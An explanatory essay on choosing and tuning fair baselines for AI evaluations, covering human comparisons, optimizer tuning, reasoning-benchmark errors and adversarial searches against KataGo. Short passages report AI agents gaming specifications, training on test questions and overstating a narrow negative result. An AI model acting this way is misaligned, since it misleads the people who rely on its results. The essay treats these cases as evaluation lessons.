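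A leaflet is still the right control for a clinic that hands out leaflets and wants to know whether to switch to a chatbot. The clinic's patients would get the chatbot's attention along with its content, so the comparison should include the effects of both. The matched control is more useful to a developer who claims the techniques work, or to a clinic that could buy a cheaper chatbot without them.

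Druart and colleagues write that the controls in these trials are often poorly matched, but they planned their review to find out how often. They published the plan in March 2026, before screening any studies, and no results had appeared by early December.

### Average drivers and careful drivers

Whether an AI system outperforms humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, working under the same conditions as the AI system. This is a sensible baseline for general abilities, but less so for a job like accounting, where an employer would choose among trained accountants.

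Driverless cars have some of the most detailed human benchmarks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Compared with its human benchmark, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving death or serious injury and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the benchmark).

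The benchmark covers all human-driven passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, including those with drunk or distracted drivers. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used a similar benchmark in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Quartz (2026) described an earlier set of figures as a comparison with people driving "identical routes", a stricter comparison than Waymo made. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, for example, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

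Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on location. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). But the reduction relative to human drivers was larger in San Francisco (90% compared with 71%) because the human rate there was more than three times as high.

The injury benchmark also includes a correction for crashes that people never report to the police, which US regulators estimate are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

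A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis can reasonably compare them with the average driver, because the taxis would mostly replace ordinary traffic. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take one needs a stricter comparison. In other research, Waymo has used a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. That seems unlikely, since careful drivers also get hit by careless ones and the figures count crashes regardless of fault.

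Part of the gap could come from the car. The human benchmark includes old vehicles with fewer safety features, so a comparison with people driving the latest models would better isolate the effect of the driving software. A passenger might care more about a comparison with human taxi drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data that would allow a similar one.

### The best of several experts

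*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a much stronger human baseline. It tests how well a model designs experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, the model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and at least two attempted each task under the same limits as the models. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task.

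Taking the best attempt makes the baseline depend on how many experts took part. If experts' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two would average 67 and the best of ten 91, while the average expert would still score 50. The baseline can also combine scores from several people, because different experts can be best at different tasks. The models' results are averages over six runs per task, so the models had no such advantage.

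Claude Opus 5.5 still beat this baseline. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much to reach the same score. Its final scores, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, were only 1.14 times the experts'. Both figures come from the same runs, so anyone quoting "2.3 times" should say that it refers to computing time. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. A laboratory could run the model about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result, so a comparison at equal cost might favour the model even more.

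The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This rule makes sense for comparing human judgement with a model's, but a laboratory deciding whether to replace its researchers should compare the model with researchers who use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, allowed its human participants an AI coding assistant. Two people attempted each task, and on most tasks the AI system did worse than the better of the two. "Better than humans" therefore means something different in each test, though the tests differ in too many other ways to show how much the assistant mattered.

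Some researchers prefer not to use a human baseline. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, sets its pass mark by what the work requires. It points out that a human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how much time they had and whether anyone checked their work. A fixed standard avoids those choices and is enough for a firm that needs to know whether a spreadsheet is usable, but it doesn't show whether the firm's own staff would do better. For tests that include people, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to report the human scores with their uncertainty and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

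## Tuning the baselines as hard as the new method

A comparison can include the right baseline and still be unfair. In the benefits example, the new design beat the older model with its default prompt but lost to the same model with a carefully written one. Most AI methods have settings, such as the wording of a prompt or the size of each training step. Tuning is the search for good settings, and the tuning budget is the number of trial runs, or the amount of compute, used in that search.

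Developers tend to tune their own method more than the baselines because they run it constantly while they build it. The table lists four common ways a baseline ends up at a disadvantage.

| Handicap | How it lowers the baseline's score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Default or inherited settings | The settings suited another task, model size or method | Search for better ones |
| Unsuitable prompt or answer parser | The model misreads the task, or the marking software misses a correct answer | Try several prompts and read some answers marked wrong |
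| Less compute | The baseline gets fewer attempts, shorter answers or less training | Match the limits |
| Old published score | Someone has since got more out of the same method | Look for the best score anyone has reported for it |

### How the tuning budget can decide the winner

Suppose a developer tunes by trying settings at random and keeping the best result. With random settings, the baseline's scores spread evenly from 60 to 80, and the new method's from 58 to 79. The expected best of n trials is then

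expected best = low + range × n / (n + 1)

The fraction n / (n + 1) appears because n random points divide a line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point has n of those gaps below it.

| Trials | Baseline, expected best | New method, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| 5 | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| 10 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| 50 | 79.6 | 78.6 |

The baseline scores higher in every row. But a developer who gives the new method 50 trials and the baseline one will compare 78.6 with 70 and report a gain of almost nine points. With 50 trials each, the baseline scores one point higher, and it passes the new method's 50-trial score after only 14 trials.

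Even when the budgets are equal, the winner can also depend on their size. Suppose a third method is easy to use but limited, with scores from 68 to 76. It beats the baseline by 72 to 70 with one trial, ties with two, and loses with three or more. The third method is therefore better for someone who will use the default settings, while the baseline is better for someone who can run 50 trials. Both people can make the right choice from a curve of each method's expected best score against the number of trials, but not from a single score per method.

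Real scores rarely spread evenly, so the formula is only a rough guide. A developer who has already run 100 random trials can get a realistic curve from them. For a budget of five, the developer draws five of the 100 results at random, notes the best, repeats this many times and averages the best scores. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) did this for four optimizers, the rules that adjust a neural network during training. With up to five trials, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because only 1% of its settings did very badly, compared with at least 70% for each of the others. With larger budgets, NAdamW and Muon overtook it.

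### Faster training or a slow baseline?

Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims by tuning AdamW and ten alternatives equally carefully on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

Several of the earlier papers used AdamW with settings from the recipe OpenAI published with GPT-3 in 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. A new optimizer could therefore look twice as fast as AdamW run with the GPT-3 settings without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

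They started tuning each optimizer from settings close to those its inventors recommended. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the model's prediction error, and repeated this until no change helped. They tuned every setting this way for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. For six more combinations, they tuned only the settings whose best value had varied across the first six. For the largest models, where a full search would take too much compute, they predicted the best settings with a formula fitted to results from the smaller ones. They checked the formula against a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings were almost as good as the best ones it found.

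They measured speed by how much training text each optimizer needs:

speed-up = text AdamW needs to reach a given error / text the new optimizer needs to reach it

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Tuning explains only part of the drop from 2 to 1.1, because the speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as the models grew, even with AdamW well tuned throughout. Tests on small models alone would not have shown this decline, even with a perfect baseline. Wen and colleagues note that the inventors of one optimizer, Soap, had tuned AdamW separately, and that the speedup they claimed, 1.4 times, was the closest to what the new tests found.

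Even 1.1 times may overstate the practical benefit. On ten standard tests, the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% and the one trained with Muon averaged 67.0%. Muon also requires more computation per step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that got this increase below 10%, but an increase near 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1-times gain. For this reason, *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers, argues that a fair comparison must also include running time and memory.

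Studies that tune carefully can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues found at about the same time that two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Their batches were at least four times as large as those in the other study's most thorough experiments, because they had more hardware to use. A laboratory choosing an optimizer should therefore give more weight to the study whose hardware is closer to its own.

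A well-tuned baseline can even do well under a new method's name. Kasimbeg and colleagues report the results of a contest in which 13 entries each had to train nine different networks with one fixed set of settings. An entry based on AdEMAMix, which is AdamW with an added long-term memory of past adjustments, came second. But this entry phased the memory in over 500,000 steps, and the training runs lasted only roughly 8,000 to 113,000. The memory therefore barely took effect, and the entry was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the memory came twelfth.

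### Prompts, parsers and attempts in tests of reasoning

Settings also matter when researchers test the trained model. Many recent papers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematical reasoning. The model attempts practice problems, and training makes rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The natural baseline is the same model before this training.

In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the original model, before this training, with the score in the model's official release or in a standardised test. Most of the papers reported a score for the original model that was much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the original model did in a proper test. They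 suggest that better prompts, worked examples, longer answer limits or better parsing could have produced much of the improvement without the extra training.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, when the rewards were random. Rewarding correct answers gained 28.8 points. The untrained model's score depends heavily on how researchers test it:

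| Test of the untrained model | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| With the official chat template | 50.6% |
| Standardised test by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3% |
| Without the chat template | 72.2% |

A chat template is the standard formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The first and last figures come from *Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This version of the model had never seen the template in training, so using it lowered the model's score. A gain of 21.4 points on 50.6% would give 72.0%, about what the model already scores without the template. *Reasoning or Memorization* concludes that much of the apparent gain on this test came from the model adapting to the template.

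That doesn't fully explain why random rewards help. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the model had probably seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a similar Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards still improved the model, but random ones gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards* and a third group of researchers offer other explanations, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers the question open.

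Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not rerun the models, which weakens the evidence from the seven papers. A better test might raise the trained model's score as well as the untrained model's, leaving the gain intact. Ruling that out requires testing both models in the same way.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much test conditions affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. They then retested published models with the best settings they could find for each one, and averaged ten runs on the smallest tests.

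The table shows AIME'24 scores for three models trained with reinforcement learning from the same smaller model. The published scores and a second set of retests come from *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Published | Retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Retest by Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
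| Starting model | not listed | 28.7% | not listed |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Of these three, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a significant improvement across tests only for DeepScaleR. Open-RS3's apparent lead came mainly from a high score for the new model, so a test can favour the new method as well as handicap the baseline. The errors don't all run in one direction, since Tu and colleagues found some models that scored better in the retest than in the original paper.

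Reinforcement learning did help models that had not already learned to reason from another model's worked solutions. Three versions of reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. But the model that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%, so an engineer who only wanted the best score would have done better to download that model.

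The number of attempts is another source of unfairness. Tu and colleagues describe papers that count a problem as solved if any of several attempts by the trained model is right, while giving the untrained model fewer attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 83% with eight attempts. Tu and colleagues ask researchers to plot accuracy against the number of attempts, k, for both models. This plot is like a tuning curve, but it varies the number of attempts at a question instead of the number of settings tried.

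### Baseline scores that others have already beaten

A researcher can copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of running it, or can run it badly and get a worse score than others already have. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) measured how common low baseline scores are in graph learning, where models make predictions about networks such as molecules or linked web pages. Ritzert used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked for each result whether another paper had already recorded a significantly better score for the same method on the same data.

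In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was worse than a score already on record for the same method. The shortfall was often large enough that, in 38.5% of the cases Ritzert measured, using the better score closed at least half of the gap to the best method. Suppose a paper reports 80 points for a baseline that had already scored 85 in another paper, and the best method of any kind scores 90. The better score closes half of the baseline's gap to the best method. A new method with 88 points would seem to beat the baseline by eight points, when the true margin is three.

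The 67.1% figure probably overstates the problem, because one low result was enough to count a paper and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. If a paper has 30 results and each has a 2.5% chance of looking too low by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975^30, or about 53%. When neither paper reported how much its scores varied, any difference counted as significant. The software may also have matched results from slightly different tests. The share of individual results that fell short was much smaller, at 29.6% on the worst data set.

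Papers fell short less often on a group of data sets whose organisers maintain a public leaderboard. That fits the idea that some researchers don't know about the better score, and a leaderboard makes it easy to look up.

Simple methods are under-tuned too. On the small Cornell data set, the best recorded score for a plain neural network that ignores the links between items beats every more elaborate method in 57.3% of the papers that use the data set.

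### A procedure for fair tuning

A developer can avoid most of these problems by treating every serious baseline as follows.

1. Before the main runs, write down the search method, the budget and the settings to search for each method. Use the same search method and budget for all of them, and report roughly how many trials the new method had during its development.
2. Give each method a range of settings that suits it. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls a model's parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Using 0.1 for both would look even-handed but would favour AdamW. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, widen the range.
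3. Choose the settings on one set of data and report the score on another. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for medical data in tables, checks for cases where a longer search improves the score used to choose the settings but worsens the score on new data.
4. Compare the tuned baseline with the best published score for it under the same test conditions. If the tuned version is worse, look for the reason, and report the published score too if the difference remains.
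5. Repeat the final runs with different random seeds, which change the chance elements of a run. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten on tests as small as AIME'24.
6. Plot the expected best score against the budget for every method.

The fourth step takes the least work, since it requires only a literature search, and it would have caught many of the low scores in the graph-learning papers. It can't help when every earlier paper used the same poor settings, as several did with AdamW.

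A well-tuned baseline can still lose to the new method. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had AI agents try to improve 20 published scientific models. Ten of the published versions had fixed settings, so the agents might have improved on them only by tuning those settings. When an agent could change only the settings, with the same time and hardware, it recovered a small part of the gain. This result makes it much more convincing that the agents did more than tune.

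### Why equal budgets are not neutral

Inventors of new methods can object that equal tuning budgets favour old ones, because an established method comes with settings that thousands of people have already improved. In the earlier example, if the baseline's default settings come from a thousand past trials, its first trial scores about 80, while the new method's first trial still averages 68.5. A comparison with one trial each would show a gap of more than 11 points between two methods whose best scores differ by one point.

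This objection is fair when the claim is about which idea is better, but much less so when the claim is about which method to use today, because a user benefits from those past trials without having to repeat them. A developer can report one comparison with each method at its best known settings and another after a fresh search for each method's settings.

Inherited settings can hurt the old method, as they did with AdamW, or the new one, when its inventor borrows values that suit the baseline. For example, Kron, one of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, beats AdamW only with a weight decay of about 0.5, five times the conventional value.

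Methods with more settings are at a further disadvantage. Trying every combination of two values per setting takes 8 trials for a method with three settings and 128 for a method with seven, so a budget of 100 trials is enough only for the first. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is unavoidable in practice, because users have limited budgets too. The table shows their results for four optimizers with 100 trials each. A higher score means faster training, averaged over nine tasks.

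| Optimizer | Settings to tune | Same settings for every task | Best settings for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW is the best choice for someone who wants one set of settings for all tasks, and Muon is clearly the best for someone who can tune it for each one.

Whether two tuning budgets are equal also depends on the unit. A six-hour limit allows 360 trials of a method that takes a minute per trial, but only six of one that takes an hour. *TabBioMed* sets equal time limits and notes that the resulting searches are not equally thorough. Giving each method the same number of trials instead lets the slow method use far more computing. Time or money is usually the better unit for a buyer, who has to pay for the search. A researcher who wants to know how good each method can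 get should keep searching until neither improves.

Even then, the ranking of the methods can take longer to settle than their scores. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms that learn to control robots and play games, with up to 200 trials for each algorithm on each data set. On tasks with continuous movements, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to become final. The paper still recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. With that many trials, a large lead is probably reliable, but a developer whose method leads by a point should run more before calling it better.

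## Searching for a rival that beats the design

Even if a developer tunes its baselines carefully, the strongest rival may not be among them. Critics may eventually find that rival, but often after buyers have acted on the claim. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go much better than any human, appeared in 2019, and professional players have used it to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) beat it with a trick that a human can learn, and as far as they know, nobody had used the trick before. They found it because they set out to beat KataGo specifically. A developer can arrange the same kind of search before publishing a claim.

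### The search loop

1. Write down the measure and what counts as a feasible rival, including limits on cost, speed and data. Agree how much effort each round of search will get.
2. Give the search to someone who gains if the design loses, such as a competitor, the buyer's technical staff or a contractor on a bonus. Let them study the design, but keep the final test data from them.
3. Test the best rival they find on the final test data, and add it to the comparison set.
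4. If the rival wins, improve the design or narrow the claim.
5. Search again, and stop when a full round of the agreed effort finds no rival that wins.

Security researchers follow a similar rule of testing a defence against attackers who know how it works (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

In the benefits example, suppose a feasible rival can cost up to 1.5 times as much per enquiry as the new design, and each round lasts 40 hours. The agency's technical staff search for rivals. The figures are again invented and exact.

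| Round | Best rival found | Rival resolves | Design resolves | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older model, careful prompt | 75% | 74% | Improves the design's own prompt, which raises it to 78% |
| 2 | The same, with the hardest tenth of enquiries going to staff | 79% | 78% | Narrows the claim to systems that work without staff |
| 3 | Another company's model | 76% | 78% | Stops |

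The rival in round 2 wins because staff resolve 70% of the hardest enquiries, while the older model resolves only 30%. Passing the hardest tenth of enquiries to staff therefore adds 4 percentage points, and the combined system costs 1.3 times as much as the model alone. The developer's narrower claim is true, but the agency might sensibly buy the rival.

The loop has to end with a search. If the developer had stopped after improving the prompt in round 1, nobody would have tried to beat the version on sale. The developer has to decide in advance how much effort to put into the search and what counts as a feasible rival. A developer who can stop at any time will stop when the design is ahead, and one who can change the definition later could exclude any rival, for example by deciding after round 2 that systems with staff had never counted.

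### Best responses and the double-oracle method

In game theory, the rival that does best against one particular design is its best response. If Π is the set of feasible rivals,

best response to π = the π′ in Π with the highest P(π′ preferred to π)

On a fixed test, the best response to any design is the rival with the highest score. When judges compare pairs of answers, the best response can depend on the design. In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time, so the best response to A is C, to B is A, and to C is B.

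A developer who keeps replacing the design with whatever beat it would therefore go from A to C to B and back to A, winning 60% of votes at every step and making no progress. The double-oracle method avoids this by keeping every policy found so far. In each round it works out the best mixture of those policies, then looks through the whole class for a best response to that mixture. (An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response. A game with two players needs one for each, but designs that compete for votes all come from the same class, so one is enough.)

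| Policies found so far | Best mixture of them | Best response in the whole class | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A alone | C | 60% |
| A, C | C alone | B | 60% |
| A, B, C | A third each | None wins | 50% |

When no policy beats the mixture, the method has found the von Neumann winner of the whole class. If the class is finite, the search must stop, because every round that doesn't end it adds a new policy, and it can stop long before it has tried them all.

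A developer can borrow the main idea without using a mixture, by retesting each revised design against every rival from earlier rounds. What the developer can't borrow is the guarantee, which depends on an oracle that never misses the best response. People and AI systems do miss it. Wang and colleagues use the term "exploitability" for how much better a best response does than the result of perfect play by both sides. With votes, perfect play gives each side 50%, so

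exploitability(π) = max over π′ in Π of P(π′ preferred to π) − 50%

A has an exploitability of 10 points, and the equal mixture has none. If a search finds a rival that wins 58% of votes against the design, the design's exploitability is at least 8 points. But a search that finds no rival that beats the design puts no upper limit on its exploitability.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute a best response exactly. Researchers approximate one by training a neural network to beat the current policies. Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, does this in a loop like the one above. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, against a league of opponents. Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods may take more computing but produce programs harder to exploit than those trained only against themselves.

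### Building simple rivals automatically

Reviewers of a scientific paper rarely have time to build a rival. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do it for them. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that introduced or studied a deep-learning method, published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The tasks included predicting how well chemicals dissolve and how strongly drugs bind to proteins.

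For each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got the training data and had to write one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four ordinary processors. It had no internet access and could not use models that someone had already trained. Ellington and colleagues made five separate attempts per task and measured each with a ratio they call simple baseline strength:

strength = (M_baseline − M_trivial) / (M_deep − M_trivial)

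M_baseline is the score of Claude's script, M_deep is the published score of the deep-learning method, and M_trivial is the score of a trivial predictor. A strength of 0 means the script is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published method. On the enquiry line, the leaflet resolves 30% and the original new design resolves 74%. Keyword search resolves 52%, so its strength is 22/44, or 0.5. The careful prompt resolves 75%, so its strength is 45/44, or about 1.02.

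Ellington and colleagues took the median attempt for each task. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the script matched or beat the published method. On a typical task, then, the deep-learning method was still ahead, but its lead was only a small part of the gain a reader might have credited to it.

"Simple" refers more to the effort that went into the scripts than to the scripts themselves. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, but 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. More effort may have helped a little. In a separate comparison on nine tasks, mean strength was 0.88 for a single attempt and 0.96 when Claude could keep revising its script for five hours, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

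Claude did almost as well without the papers' text as with it. On the same nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 with a paper's full text and 0.82 with no text. It fell to 0.17 when Claude had the abstract but no training data. An outsider can therefore seriously challenge a published method if its developers release their data, but can do little otherwise.

The study has several limits:

- The task documentation stated the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, so Claude often knew what it had to beat. It never had the test answers, and an audit found no sign that any script in the main experiment used the published score.
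- Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed without producing a score, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. The main figures leave them out. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and doesn't change the median.
- The tasks come from open-access papers with public data, and were the first set that covered enough fields and journals. Papers whose data are private may have stronger or weaker methods.
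- Each script ran on one split of the data. For 13 tasks, the published score was a single number for a method tested on several splits, so some near-ties could go either way.
- Nobody reran the deep-learning methods under the same limits, and Claude may have seen some of the papers or data in training.

The ratio also depends on the trivial predictor. If the agency's trivial option were to give no answer, which resolves nothing, keyword search would have a strength of 52/74, or 0.70 instead of 0.5. A paper may also have aims besides accuracy, such as explaining a biological process, which a script with the same score doesn't do. But when a paper's claim is about accuracy, this test is easy enough to be worth running before publication.

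### A rival that wins without being better

Wang and colleagues trained a second Go program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, using only games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

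The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, at a setting where KataGo plays much better than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily.

This is another circle, much more extreme than the 60% example. The adversary is close to a best response to KataGo but is a terrible Go player. If Wang and colleagues had trained a stronger player than KataGo, they would have hesitated to call it an attack. They looked for a circle because a circle indicates that the adversary is exploiting a specific weakness.

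When judges compare designs in pairs, a search for rivals can find one that beats the new design but loses to others. Suppose a rival on the enquiry line learns to spot the new design's typical mistakes and points them out to claimants. It could win most votes against the new design and still lose to the older model. Before calling such a rival the better design, the agency should test it against the rest of the comparison set and measure the share of enquiries it resolves.

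The rival still refutes the claim that nothing beats the design. How much that matters depends on who will face the design. A student who wants a strong practice partner can keep using KataGo. Someone who runs a tournament with prize money can't ignore the rival's trick, because people can learn it. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert player, learned it from the rival's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

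The Go work also went through several rounds of search and repair:

| Round | What the search found | Repair | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A way to trick KataGo into ending the game early, which won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead | A rule against passing too early | The adversary lost all 1,000 games |
| 2 | The ring trick, which won 97.3% even when KataGo looked ahead | KataGo's developers added ring positions to 0.08% of its training games | The adversary lost all 50 games at one low setting |
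| 3 | A new version of the ring trick, which won 47% of 400 games at a high setting | | |

The first adversary took about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, and the second took about 2,200. Someone with a limit of 100 days per round would have found the early-passing trick, added the rule, found nothing in the next round and stopped. Stopping there would have been reasonable, but they could safely have concluded only that no rival was found in 100 days of computing.

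### Contests and prizes

An open contest keeps the search going after the developer has stopped. The organiser publishes the rules and the current record, which anyone can try to beat. In the CIFAR speedrun, for example, entrants compete to train a neural network to classify small pictures with 94% accuracy in the shortest time on a single graphics processor. Companies also post data and prizes on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests. AI agents now take part in these searches too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a project that reports agents beating the human record in a similar race to train a small language model.

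Entrants want to win, so they have good reason to find rivals that the developer would rather not find, but also to exploit loose rules. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with the best speedrun result and a habit of following a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes a contest-like test in which agents had to improve small language models. Some agents trained the models on the test questions. A contest organiser should therefore keep the test data secret and inspect a winning entry before changing the record.

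If nobody claims a prize, perhaps nobody tried very hard. Someone who thinks they have a 10% chance of winning $20,000 should spend at most $2,000 worth of effort. When a design looks close to unbeatable, that chance is low and few people will bother, so the design may get less scrutiny than weaker ones. A developer can reduce this problem by paying some searchers for their time as well as for a win, and by publishing the number of serious entries.

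### What a failed search shows

How convincing a failed search is depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a better feasible rival exists, and d the chance that the search would find one if it did. After a search finds nothing,

chance that a better rival exists = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the chance p that a better rival exists is 50% before the search. If a searcher who would find such a rival 90% of the time finds none, the chance falls to about 9%. If the searcher would find it only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 47%.

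It is hard to know d, but we can get an idea of it by giving the searcher a problem for which a better rival is known to exist. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors and had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong baseline. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen it.

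GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Anyone relying on these agents to find a rival to the old baseline would have wrongly concluded that it was very hard to beat. One problem and two models are too few to estimate d, and newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat such an agent's failure as strong evidence that a design is hard to beat.

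Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and presented this as a general negative result. Viet Nguyen, an author on the original paper, called that a kind of "proof by example".

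The original authors rejected both agents' papers. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made their judgments harsher, but the agents' own automated reviewers never recommended acceptance either. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so it would be badly misleading to claim that they searched for six days with $3,000.

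*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often underused their budget in tests where they had to learn a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. Agents can also spend too quickly. According to R&D World, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could no longer use. A stopping rule should therefore count the time and money that searchers use rather than the amounts they were offered.

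The same number of hours can also allow very different amounts of searching. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

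Searchers can miss a rival because they lack one piece of information. On a task about predicting finger forces from nerve signals, Ellington and colleagues report a strength of 1.01 when Claude could read the task's documentation and 0.15 when it couldn't. The difference is probably due to a single instruction in the documentation, to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement.

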